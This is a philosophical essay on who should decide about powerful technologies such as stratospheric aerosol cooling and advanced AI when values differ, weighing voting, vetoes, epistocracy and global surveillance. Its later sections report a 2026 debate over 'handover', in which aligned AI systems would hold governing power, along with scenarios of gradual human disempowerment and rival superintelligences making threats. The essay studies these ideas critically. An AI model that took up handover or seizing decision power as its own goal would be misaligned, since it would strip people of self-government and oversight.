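# Who Should Decide About Powerful Technology When Human Values Differ

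## What can be distributed, and what goes wrong in human choices

Some technologies change life for everyone, including people who never wanted them. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. Heritable gene editing, deliberate cooling of the climate and advanced artificial intelligence may turn out to be others. It is hard to say who should decide whether and how to use such a technology, because people disagree about what is good, often fail to do what they themselves think is good, and tend to assume that others share their values. Some answers would distribute decision power, which means giving many people a real part in the decision. The opposite is concentration of power, in which one person or a small group can decide alone.

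"Distribute" is ambiguous, though, so a single example will help. Suppose that twenty countries can each afford to cool the planet by stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft spread sulphur high in the atmosphere, where it forms fine droplets that reflect a little sunlight back to space. Their governments disagree about whether anyone should do it. Some face deadly heat and want to start soon. Others fear that it could disrupt their rainfall, or think that nobody has the right to set the world's temperature. Because they all share one atmosphere, they cannot each have their way.

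The number twenty is an assumption, chosen to keep the case simple. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a large programme that would lower temperatures by 1°C by midcentury, a faster pace than they think sensible. It would need a hundred or more purpose-built aircraft and cost tens of billions of dollars a year. They count about ten states with the technical means, and judge that only the United States and China could carry it through against strong opposition. SRM360, an information site on reflecting sunlight, expects that much of the world would see a lone deployment as illegitimate, and that sanctions or even military strikes could follow. A slower and smaller programme would cost far less, and more countries could undertake it. In the simplified case, any of the twenty can launch and nobody can stop it by force.

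### Four things to distribute

Now someone proposes to spread power over this decision among the twenty. There are at least four things the proposal could mean.

It could mean a vote, in which each government casts one ballot and all of them abide by the result. If eleven favour cooling, the other nine have to live with cooling they voted against. It could mean a veto, in which case the planes stay on the ground until all twenty agree. Or it could mean that each country keeps the ability to act alone, and the planes fly as soon as one government sends them.

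Each of these rules gives every country equal formal power, but the same opinions can lead to different results under different rules. Cooling needs eleven supporters under the vote, twenty under the veto and one if any country may act alone. If seven governments are in favour, the planet is cooled only if countries may act alone. If fifteen are in favour, it is also cooled under the vote, but the veto still blocks it. We therefore can't predict what will happen to the climate from knowing only that power is spread widely.

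The amount of cooling can also vary, so the country that wants the most can add to whatever the others do and set the temperature for all of them. This is called the "free driver" problem, and SRM360 warns that one deployment could set off others by countries that want more cooling. Even when several agents all mean well, they will take harmful actions too often if any one of them can act alone, a pattern that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

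The fourth thing is a share of the resources or the benefits. A fund that compensates farmers whose rains fail gives them money but no say. A country that receives a share of the resources, such as its own fleet of aircraft, also gains the ability to act. People who could agree about dividing the gains from a technology may still fight over who controls it, in large part because a global temperature can't be divided into twenty parts as money can.

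All four also leave open who is included in the distribution. In the case as described, the rest of the world's countries have no seat, and Horton and colleagues urge decision-makers to find ways of representing them, especially those in the Global South. Within each of the twenty countries, a single leader may cast the vote, so power that is spread across governments can still be concentrated inside each one.

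### Democratic control and open access

The same ambiguity has caused confusion in the politics of AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that companies and commentators use "democratisation" for four things: wider use of AI systems, wider participation in developing them, wider distribution of the profits, and wider influence over decisions about all three (governance). Use and development correspond roughly to the ability to act in the aerosol case, profits to a share of the benefits, and governance to a vote or a veto.

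The four can conflict. If the public wants restrictions on some kind of AI system, then democratic governance means restricting access. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which few people need and which users can easily repurpose to find toxins. Treaties on nuclear weapons and legal limits on certain medicines restrict access in the same way. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because whether wide access is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect.

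Democratic control of aerosol cooling conflicts with letting each country keep its own fleet of planes. If the twenty countries vote against cooling, the vote is binding only if the countries that lost it cannot release aerosols on their own. Democratic control would therefore require every country to give up the ability to act alone.

But access can also protect people from being outvoted. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, whose citizens vote on everything that anyone builds there. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy and contrasts it with a pluralist kind, in which people with very different beliefs have control and veto points over how they are governed but cannot impose one vision of the good life on each other. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing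 ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, applies this contrast to AI far more capable than people. He uses "democratizing" to mean that many people have access to such AI, rather than that a democratic government controls a single system or that a single system obeys a popular vote.

Dickens does not much like his own plan, though he calls it less bad than many others, and he would prefer a treaty to pause development. If attack is easier than defence, bad actors with a personal superintelligence could do catastrophic damage. Whoever builds the system may also decline to share it, and he gives a gradual scheme for getting around this perhaps a 1–10% chance of working. The plan also protects only those who can be given access, and he points out that factory-farmed chickens will not get AI assistants.

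Whether a decision can be left to individuals depends a good deal on the kind of technology. A mosque leaves its neighbours' lives much as they were, but a fleet of aerosol planes alters the weather for people on another continent. Masley himself holds that ordinary people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons.

### What makes a technology powerful

Here, a technology is powerful when it has large effects on people who did not choose it and those effects are hard to reverse. A space telescope is a great technical achievement but is not powerful in this sense. The extreme case is lock-in, a decision that later people cannot reverse.

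Aerosol cooling clearly meets the condition about effects. The choice is also hard to reverse, though not strictly locked in. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a government that regrets the choice can stop by grounding the planes. But if greenhouse gases have kept building up, the warming the droplets had masked will return within years instead of decades, and the return will be worse the longer the programme has run.

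Released software comes closer to real lock-in because nobody can recall the files once they spread. Meta at first gave the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that make up the trained system) only to approved researchers. Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked them within about a week, after which anyone could download them from a file-sharing network. A society can hold a vote again next year, but it may have no way to withdraw an ability once everyone has it. Concentrated power can also become permanent. Dickens lists permanent dictatorship among the things that superhuman AI might make easier.

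### Weakness, wrongdoing and disagreement

How much the distribution of power matters depends on what people do with the power they get. Their choices can go wrong because they behave badly, misread each other, or do not follow their own judgement. Their choices can also clash when nobody has made a mistake.

Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Suppose a president concludes, all things considered, that her country should wait for more tests. Then, in a heatwave before an election, she orders the flights while still thinking it a mistake. Socrates held that this never happens, because people act against what is best only out of ignorance. Aristotle replied in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". He then had to explain how someone can judge rightly and still lack self-control.

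Donald Davidson (1970), in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, gave the problem its modern form. On his definition an agent acts with weakness of will if she acts intentionally, believes that some alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The trouble comes from two principles that are both hard to give up:

- If an agent judges one action better than another, she wants to do it more.
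- If she wants to do it more, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do it if she intentionally does either.

Together, the two principles seem to make the president's action impossible. Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, a judgement of that form is relative to a body of reasons, while the two principles concern an unconditional judgement that one action is better. On this account, the president can believe that her reasons, taken together, favour waiting without concluding outright that waiting is better. If that is possible, both principles can be true and she can still order the flights.

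Davidson also separated weakness of will from vice. He describes a man who has settled in bed without brushing his teeth. The man judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay there, since his teeth are strong and getting up may spoil his sleep. He gets up anyway out of a sense of duty, so following his conscience means acting against his better judgement. Similarly, a president who judged that cooling would save many lives and then lost her nerve would be just as weak-willed as the one who ordered the flights.

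Weakness of will is hard to identify from outside. An observer who sees only the flights cannot tell whether the president was weak, was insincere about waiting, or had changed her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something does it if she can. On this view, apparent weakness must be either real inability or lip service to other people's standards. Most people will find this too strong, because they have failed to do things they could have done and sincerely thought they should do.

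Moral failure is doing wrong through selfishness, indifference, corruption or evasion of responsibility, whatever one's stated values. In the aerosol case, a minister approves the flights because his brother's firm sells the sulphur. He may feel no conflict about this, so moral failure can occur without weakness of will. Both are present if he knows he ought to refuse but takes the money with a bad conscience. Less dramatic moral failures are probably more common. Seger and colleagues point to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which many blame on a series of cost-cutting decisions by BP, and think it reasonable to expect similar haste from AI companies in fierce competition.

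Value disagreement is disagreement that would remain if all parties agreed on the facts. For example, two governments might accept the same forecast that cooling the climate will prevent many deaths from heat but bring drought to one region. One wants to save the greater number, and the other holds that nobody may knowingly impose a drought on people who never agreed to it. If they disagreed about whether the drought would come, their disagreement would be factual, and better climate science might end it. Real disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. In the debate over editing human embryos, some critics doubt that the technique can be shown to be safe, while others object to "playing God", an objection that safety trials cannot resolve.

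People also disagree about who should decide. Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019), in *Regulating Genome Editing*, distinguish this from disagreement about the technology itself and consider it arguably more troublesome, because it can leave a technology unregulated or regulated in a way that alienates much of the public. Unfortunately, the two disagreements are linked, since people who think gene editing desirable typically favour permissive rules and people who object to it favour strict ones. Similarly, among the twenty countries, those that want cooling would probably argue for national freedom, and those that fear it would probably argue for a veto.

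Projection is assuming without evidence that others share one's values. A delegate from a hot country is projecting if they declare that anyone would choose fewer deaths from heat but never ask the countries that put their rains first. Masley describes something similar, writing that people who want society built around the majority's values often need to invent a story in which ordinary people secretly agree with them. Not every claim to speak for everyone is projection. Opponents of new data centres say that no one is asking for them, but Masley thinks that in a relaxed conversation they would admit that a decent number of people are. His essay is commentary and does not measure how often people misjudge others' values. If the mistake is common, it affects every arrangement above, because a government that projects will mistake its own wishes for the world's, whether it votes, blocks or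 acts alone.

A further question is whether there is a right answer for these people to miss. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, a government could have every scientific fact right and still be mistaken about whether to cool the planet. Anti-realists deny this. Some think moral claims express attitudes, others that they are true only relative to a person's or group's standpoint, and others that they are all false.

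### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle who should decide. We can use moral argument to identify the reasons for giving everyone a say and to check whether a person who accepts them is being consistent, but not to predict what a council of twenty would do. Formal models allow some predictions. If we assume how often each government misjudges the benefits, we can calculate how often the planes will fly when they should not, though the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the assumptions.

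Finding out how people behave requires observation. Experiments can put some participants in groups or in positions of power and leave others out, which shows the effect of the difference, though usually for small stakes and over an hour or two. Surveys can measure how far values differ across countries and how badly people guess each other's views, but they rely on what people say, which may not match what they do, as the example of the president above shows. Trials of public deliberation test whether ordinary citizens, given time and access to experts, can reach a considered view on a technical subject. Their recommendations seldom bind anyone, so the trials reveal less about how the same citizens would use real power. Only case histories involve real stakes and real powerholders, meaning people whose values directly affect the outcome. But there are few such cases, each has many causes,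 and nobody can rerun one with a different rule.

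## Moral arguments for and against giving everyone a say

Suppose one of the twenty governments is certain that cooling the planet is right, and could send up its planes tonight. Most of the reasons philosophers have given for why it should ask others first are about how people ought to treat each other, and would hold even if asking didn't improve the decision.

### Reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked why people in free societies never come to agree about religion, morality and the purpose of life. He attributed some of the disagreement to selfishness and stupidity, but he thought that even careful, fair-minded people would go on disagreeing because of what he called the "burdens of judgement". The evidence is complicated, and people who agree about which considerations matter still give them different weights. Moral concepts are vague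 in borderline cases, and people apply them differently because their experiences differ. A government whose country has suffered a famine after failed rains will probably judge the risk of drought differently from one whose hospitals have filled with victims of heat, and neither is necessarily wrong.

Put roughly, the argument is:

1. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about what is good, however long they discuss it.
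2. Using political power to impose a view of the good on people who can reasonably reject it fails to treat them as free and equal.
3. Therefore, nobody may impose their own view of the good just because they believe it is true.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Joseph Raz (1990) objected in *Facing Diversity* that anyone who recommends a theory of justice must recommend it as true, and so cannot treat truth as irrelevant. Many thoughtful people also reject the premise, such as believers who think that souls are at stake. Rawls answers them partly by defining reasonable people as those who offer each other fair terms of cooperation and accept what follows from the burdens of judgement. This keeps the argument consistent, but it will persuade only those who already care about fair terms.

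The aerosol case also fits the argument badly. A rule that nobody may impose their values doesn't settle whether the planes should fly, because a decision not to cool also follows some people's values and overrides others', and people in the hottest countries may die because of it. The twenty countries share one atmosphere, so they can't avoid imposing something on somebody, and they need a fair way to choose.

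In *Law and Disagreement*, Jeremy Waldron (1999) points out that people disagree about justice and rights as well as about the good life, and still have to settle on a common course of action. He thinks a majority vote is the respectful way to do this, because it gives each person's opinion equal weight and doesn't require anyone to pretend that the disagreement has gone away.

But people disagree about procedures too. The twenty countries could vote on which rule to use, but then they would need a rule for that vote. Thomas Christiano's *Waldron on Law and Disagreement* (2000) argues that if disagreement about justice is a reason to fall back on a procedure, then disagreement about the procedure should be a reason to fall back on another procedure, and so on without end. At some point, somebody has to insist that a rule is fair although others reject it. Waldron insists on majority rule,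 but someone else could just as well insist on protecting the Muslims in Masley's imaginary town, who lose every vote about their mosque.

So disagreement gives the government with the planes a good reason not to treat its certainty as decisive. But it doesn't determine which rule the twenty should adopt.

### The people who bear the risk

If somebody else's planes cause a drought, the farmers who lose their crops can complain of more than the loss. They can also complain that nobody asked them. Philosophers build this complaint into the all-affected principle, which supports a wide say as follows:

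1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.
2. Powerful technologies affect people far beyond the company or country that builds them.
3. Therefore, those people should have a part in decisions about such technologies.

These people are hard to identify. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, asked how a voting group could decide its own membership. It can't do so by voting, because nobody yet knows who may vote. Goodin noticed that the all-affected principle may not solve this problem, because it can be circular. If the planes fly, they affect the farmers in the path of the drought, but if they stay on the ground, the farmers' rains come as usual. Whom the decision affects therefore depends on its outcome, which may in turn depend on who votes.

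Goodin's solution is to include everyone any possible outcome might affect. Since almost anything could come up for decision, this comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. He thinks the principle implies this, and he also considers less drastic substitutes, such as making a state compensate the outsiders its decisions harm. A worldwide vote would be absurd for a town's bus timetable but much less so for stratospheric aerosols, which would change the weather on every continent.

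The first premise is too strong. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice greatly affects all four, but none of them has a right to vote on it. The farmers seem to have a better claim than the suitors because a drought would damage something they already have, whereas a rejected suitor only fails to get what he hoped for. We could therefore restrict the principle to people whom a decision could seriously harm.

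But both sides of the aerosol dispute can claim to be such people. A hot country can say that other countries' greenhouse gases already endanger its citizens, and that a vote against cooling leaves them in danger. The principle then gives both sides a say but doesn't specify how much. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. A country whose harvest depends on the monsoon would then get more than one vote in twenty. This seems sensible when the stakes are crops and lives, but it is harder to apply to a country whose objection is that nobody has the right to set the world's temperature. There is no agreed measure of what that country stands to lose, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its stakes.

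### Living at another's mercy

In *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit (1997) argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The slave does as he pleases, but only because the master allows it, so he has reason to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this domination: one party can interfere in another's choices at will and doesn't have to answer for it. He considers domination bad in itself. A government that could change everyone's climate with nobody able to check it would dominate people in the rest of the world. If Pettit is right, they have a claim to share control over what that government does.

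By this argument, a fleet of aerosol planes could put other countries in the slave's position before it took off, even if every flight would do them good. The argument also counts against letting each country act alone, because if all twenty governments can launch, each is at the mercy of the other nineteen. Giving more countries the ability to launch may therefore increase domination, while giving them a vote or a veto over the planes would reduce it.

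Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, the slave's main problem is that his master might change. If he could be certain that this would never happen, he would have much less to complain about. Pettit answers that people who depend on someone's goodwill end up flattering him and censoring themselves. But a slave who had nothing to fear would have no reason to flatter anyone, so Pettit's answer works only where some doubt about the master remains, as it always does with human masters.

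Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) raises another objection. In any society, enough people could band together to oppress any one member. If the mere possibility of interference amounts to domination, then nobody has ever been free under any constitution, however democratic. The natural response is to treat domination as a matter of degree. A million would-be oppressors have to find each other, agree on a plan and risk failure, but a president with a fleet of planes only has to give an order. Pettit's argument is therefore strongest against power that one person can use quickly.

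### Knowledge and the right to rule

One of the oldest arguments for concentrating power is that some people know better than others. In Book 6 of the *Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. They call the one man who understands the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thought democracies treated wise people in much the same way.

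John Stuart Mill took a milder line in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but he would have given extra votes to people with more education or more demanding jobs, as long as the educated could not use them to pass laws in their own interest. The modern name for rule in which more knowledgeable people have more power is epistocracy. Jason Brennan (2016) defends it in *Against Democracy*, partly by comparing voters to a jury:

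1. A jury that ignores the evidence, or can't understand it, has no right to send anyone to prison.
2. Voters also make decisions that governments carry out by force, with serious effects on people's lives.
3. Many voters know little about politics and reason about it badly.
4. Therefore, if a more competent way of deciding is available, people have a claim not to live under the decisions of incompetent voters.

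Brennan discusses several ways to give political knowledge more weight in voting. One is to give extra votes to people who pass an exam. Another lets everyone vote but also gives them a short quiz on political facts and records demographic details such as income, sex and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks on the quiz, and the estimated result takes effect.

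In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but denies that this gives those people the right to rule. He asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient ought to exercise, but has no right to make him do it. For Estlund, ruling others requires a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and he thinks that any choice of wise rulers will fail this test. Educated people, for example, tend to come from certain classes and races, and may share biases that no examination would reveal.

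Brennan can ask in turn what gives the majority the right to rule, since an outvoted minority never agreed to obey it. Estlund answers that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that others are wiser, and that democracy still tends to do better than choosing at random. This defence is modest, and it depends on a factual claim about how well democracies decide, which moral argument can't establish.

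Estlund's own work also suggests an exception. In his example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, so Estlund thinks the attendant has authority over him. A government facing thousands of deaths from heat might claim authority over the other nineteen on the same grounds. But the passenger can see the wreck for himself, whereas governments disagree about whether there is a climate emergency of the kind that would justify this authority. The attendant also gives up the role once help arrives, while a cooling programme could last for generations.

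Supporters of epistocracy also have to say who counts as competent. Brennan suggests letting ordinary voters choose the definition, since people may recognise competence even if they lack it. That might work for factual knowledge, since we could probably agree on how to test whether someone understands the chemistry of aerosol droplets. But a chemist has no special insight into whether it is worse to let many people die of heat or to impose a drought on people who never agreed to it. On such questions, each side may well take the other's answer as a sign of incompetence. The argument from knowledge is therefore much stronger for disputes about facts than for disputes about values, unless there are correct values that some people know better than others.

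### Those who cannot vote

Another argument for concentrating power appeals to the all-affected principle, which is also a reason to favor a wide vote. If everyone at risk from a decision should have a part in it, then animals and future people should too. They cannot vote, and present-day voters may not care much about them, so even a wide vote could fail to satisfy the principle.

Giving every person a say still leaves out animals, which is a large omission. Dickens points out that most sentient beings alive today are non-human animals, and argues that societies that protect individual liberty have failed to protect them. Future people have a strong interest in aerosol cooling in particular, because they would inherit the programme and face rapid warming if they stopped it.

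One remedy is to appoint somebody to speak for those who can't. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews the work of public bodies and advises them but can't overrule the elected government. A veto would let the commissioner protect future people better, but it would also give one official great power over living people. The commissioner would still have to guess what future people will want, and two sincere commissioners might well disagree about that.

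Concentrating power doesn't solve the problem by itself either. A dictator who loved animals could close every factory farm even if voters never would, but an indifferent one could make farms crueller, and voters couldn't stop him. The argument supports rule by a few only if we have reason to think the few will care more than the public does. Otherwise, it supports requiring somebody to represent the interests of more people and animals.

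### When a few people could kill millions

The case for central control is different when anyone could cause a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are scarce and hard to process, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity.

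He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

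The argument for central control then runs:

1. Technology may one day let individuals or small groups kill millions of people.
2. Among billions of people, a few will want to do so.
3. Only a power that can watch everyone, and step in anywhere, could reliably stop them in time.
4. Therefore, if such a technology arrives, the world will need a power of that kind.

The second premise is hard to deny. If one person in ten million were willing, a population of eight billion would contain eight hundred such people. Persuasion and education might reduce that number, but almost certainly not to zero. Bostrom illustrates what the third premise could involve by describing a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers respond when software detects something suspicious. He recognises how dangerous this would be in the wrong hands.

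Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The Totalitarian Threat*, argues that such a system might never end. In his account, twentieth-century totalitarian governments failed largely because their later leaders lost faith in them, partly from seeing freer and richer countries. A world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. The number is a personal guess, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Central control could therefore prevent one irreversible disaster but make another, permanent totalitarianism, more likely.

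The third premise may also be too strong. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, without watching what everyone does at home. If a dangerous technology depends on something scarce, controlling that thing may be enough. The power to prevent a technology's use can also be separated from the power to use it. An international body with authority to ground aerosol planes would not need planes of its own, so somebody who captured it could block cooling but not choose the world's temperature. These options are more limited if the dangerous technology is cheap and easy to copy, as software is.

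### The handover dispute

The people running a system of global control might abuse it. In late 2026 a dispute broke out over whether AI should run such a system instead. The proposal, called handover, is that well-aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably pursue what is good for people, should hold some governing power in place of people. It revives Plato's argument for rule by guardians, with AI systems as the guardians.

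The best-known defence comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. As Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains, Alexander distinguishes handover from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Supporters of handover still put human interests first. They think that AI might serve those interests better than human rulers do. The case rests on a fear of what people would do with powerful AI:

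1. At present, a leader who wants to become a tyrant needs workers and soldiers to cooperate, and many of them would refuse.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could replace both.
3. Whoever commanded the AI soldiers, whether a president or a small committee, could then seize power permanently.
4. Therefore, it would be safer if those soldiers were loyal to democracy itself and not to any person or group.

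Parekh lists five versions of handover that Alexander considers. In the mildest, "Kemalist AI", AI soldiers protect democracy. The name recalls the Turkish army, whose officers saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the name of protecting the state. The precedent is somewhat worrying because even soldiers who are loyal to democracy have to decide for themselves when it is in danger.

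In "President Claude", an AI stands for election against human candidates. In "Parliament of Angels", every citizen has an AI delegate that votes as the citizen would if better informed, and the citizen can overrule it. The fourth version is "Night Watchman", philosophers' term for a state that does little beyond keeping order. The fifth is "God". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Alexander's suggestion that people could prompt a godlike and fully aligned AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

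These proposals would distribute power very differently. A parliament of AI delegates would leave each person with a vote, perhaps a better-informed one than they have now. An elected AI president would need voters' consent at least once, though voters might have trouble removing it later. The fifth version takes the decision away from everyone. Its supporters can argue that a state exists to provide services such as public order and help for the poor, and that citizens lose nothing when a machine provides them better.

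Teslo thinks people would lose a great deal under the rule of a benevolent AI. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. If she is right about that, the reply from Pettit's critics doesn't help the case for handover, because it requires certainty that the master would stay kind. Estlund's retort also applies, since an AI might be correct about everything and still lack the right to rule people who had not accepted it.

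Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues against the idea of a perfectly aligned ruler. He claims that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to serve. He adds that any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Rawls starts from a similar premise, that reasonable disagreement never ends. If that is true, an AI that permanently arranges the world must side with some people's values against others'. A defender could answer that the AI might leave people free to live by their own values wherever possible, but that would not resolve disagreements over things everyone shares, such as the atmosphere.

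Supporters of handover also argue that the alternatives are worse. A president who commands the military AI can use it to stage a coup, and so can a group of officials who must agree on every order. Millions of voters could approve each order directly, but few people expect a military to work that way. An employee of an AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) existed. He thought nobody could stop it from arriving. The argument depends heavily on that belief. If countries could agree not to build superintelligence, as Dickens would prefer, they would not have to choose the least bad way of living with it.

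#### Amodei's denial

The dispute reached a wider public on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic, which makes Claude, thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. She relied partly on unnamed sources, and also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning over some safety-critical decisions to AI. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

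Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post reprinted in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he noted that defenders of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted the claim, but said that societies should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it were true. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". This is roughly Estlund's point, applied to AI instead of human experts.

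Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said his view on automating tasks was mixed. He wanted limits on AI that builds more powerful AI without meaningful human supervision, and thought it might make sense to slow some uses that destroy jobs. He thought no single body should decide which tasks to automate, and that governments, companies and individual consumers should each decide some of them.

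Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is fair to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks, so her figure is best read as an impression. Amodei's sincerity does not affect whether his argument is sound.

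A more serious problem is that governing may not stay separate from doing tasks. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works there but was giving his own views, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so they have a strong incentive to step back. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of commerce, and perhaps of politics too, without anyone having proposed it. Each decision to automate could be voluntary and sensible on its own. Leaving such choices to many separate companies and consumers, as Amodei suggests, would spread out the decisions but give nobody a vote on their combined effect.

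Other critics object that Amodei's appeal to democracy comes too late. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. If the public has a right to govern AI, that right plausibly includes deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Companies have consulted members of the public about how their systems should behave, but that is a different question. As Truthdig notes, Amodei has argued that democracies need AI to resist autocracies. This may be a good reason for a democracy to choose to build it, but it does not show that any democracy has made that choice.

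One could reply that elected governments could forbid the work but have not, and that inventors do not usually need a referendum. That seems right for most inventions, but it is less convincing for a technology that its own makers think could endanger everyone, because failing to forbid something is a weak form of consent.

### An AI for everyone

Someone who distrusts both human rulers and machine ones might prefer that everybody had a powerful AI of their own. Dickens describes a way to get there in small steps:

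1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is clever but well short of superintelligent.
2. Improve the AI a little, but not enough for the new version to defeat all the existing ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new version, then return to the second step.

If the plan works, it is because the steps are small. A developer that kept a new version for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world and would lose it, so nobody would have to trust the developer's good intentions. Dickens thinks people are protected now because even the most powerful person in the world has no overwhelming advantage over the tenth most powerful. The plan is meant to preserve that situation.

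That is attractive, but Dickens thinks the plan will probably fail. Keeping the steps small requires AI to advance slowly everywhere, which he says would take a binding international agreement, monitoring of the chips that run AI, and a way to shut down the data centres of any party that broke the rules. A treaty to pause development would need much the same monitoring and enforcement, so the access plan is riskier without being obviously easier. It also needs a lot of central control. And the threat that restrains the developer is credible only if other people notice that the developer has kept something for itself, and then act together.

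Even if every step succeeded, the world would contain many superintelligent systems with different goals. Dickens worries that they might fight wars, take revenge, or threaten torture to get their way and then carry out the threats. Equal access would prevent any one of them from ruling the others, but uninvolved people and animals could still suffer.

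## Whether some values are correct, and why it matters who decides

If moral realism is true, either the governments that want to cool the planet or the ones that refuse to impose a drought may be right. Realists need not conclude that the wisest people should rule, nor anti-realists that everyone should have a say. Who should decide also depends on whether anyone can tell who has the right values, and whether people who start far apart would agree if they thought for long enough.

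### Moral truths with recognised experts

The case for concentrating power would be strongest if there were moral truths and everyone could tell who knew them, as people can tell who is a qualified surgeon. The twenty governments could then ask a moral expert whether causing the drought would be worse than allowing the deaths from heat, and follow her answer, which a vote could only make worse.

But if the governments could all recognise the expert, they could keep their votes and take her advice. They would need to give her power only if they expected to ignore her advice out of selfishness or weakness of will, and she might have the same faults. Philosophers called internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong is at least somewhat averse to it. Externalists think a person can make that judgement and not care. If the externalists are right, the expert could know that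 cooling was wrong and still order it for money. The internalist view is less worrying, but she might still act despite her aversion, like the president who ordered the flights against her own judgement. So even perfect moral knowledge would not make someone a safe ruler. One compromise would be to give the expert a veto, so that she could stop a serious wrong but could not order flights herself.

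### Moral truths without recognised experts

If there are moral truths, people probably don't agree about who knows them. A utilitarian, a Catholic bishop and a Confucian scholar may each have spent decades thinking about ethics, and each will probably think the others are wrong on important points. Anyone choosing the best judge among them would already need to know many of the answers.

People who disagree about values can sometimes still agree on a method for settling the disagreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on what a highly advanced AI should aim for, describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program an AI with his figure, but both might agree to give it the rules of scientific reasoning and let it work out the mass. Similarly, governments might agree on a way of settling a moral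 question before they know the result. The comparison is imperfect because experiments can't show that a government's values are wrong, as they can with a physicist's figure for the mass.

If nobody can identify the people with the right values, rule by a few depends on those few happening to have them. Including more people makes it more likely that at least one of them is right, but this may not help much if the others can outvote her. A veto would let her stop a wrong action but not bring about a right one, and everyone who was mistaken would have a veto too. Uncertainty about moral truth is therefore a reason to include many views, but it doesn't settle which decision rule to use.

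### No moral truths

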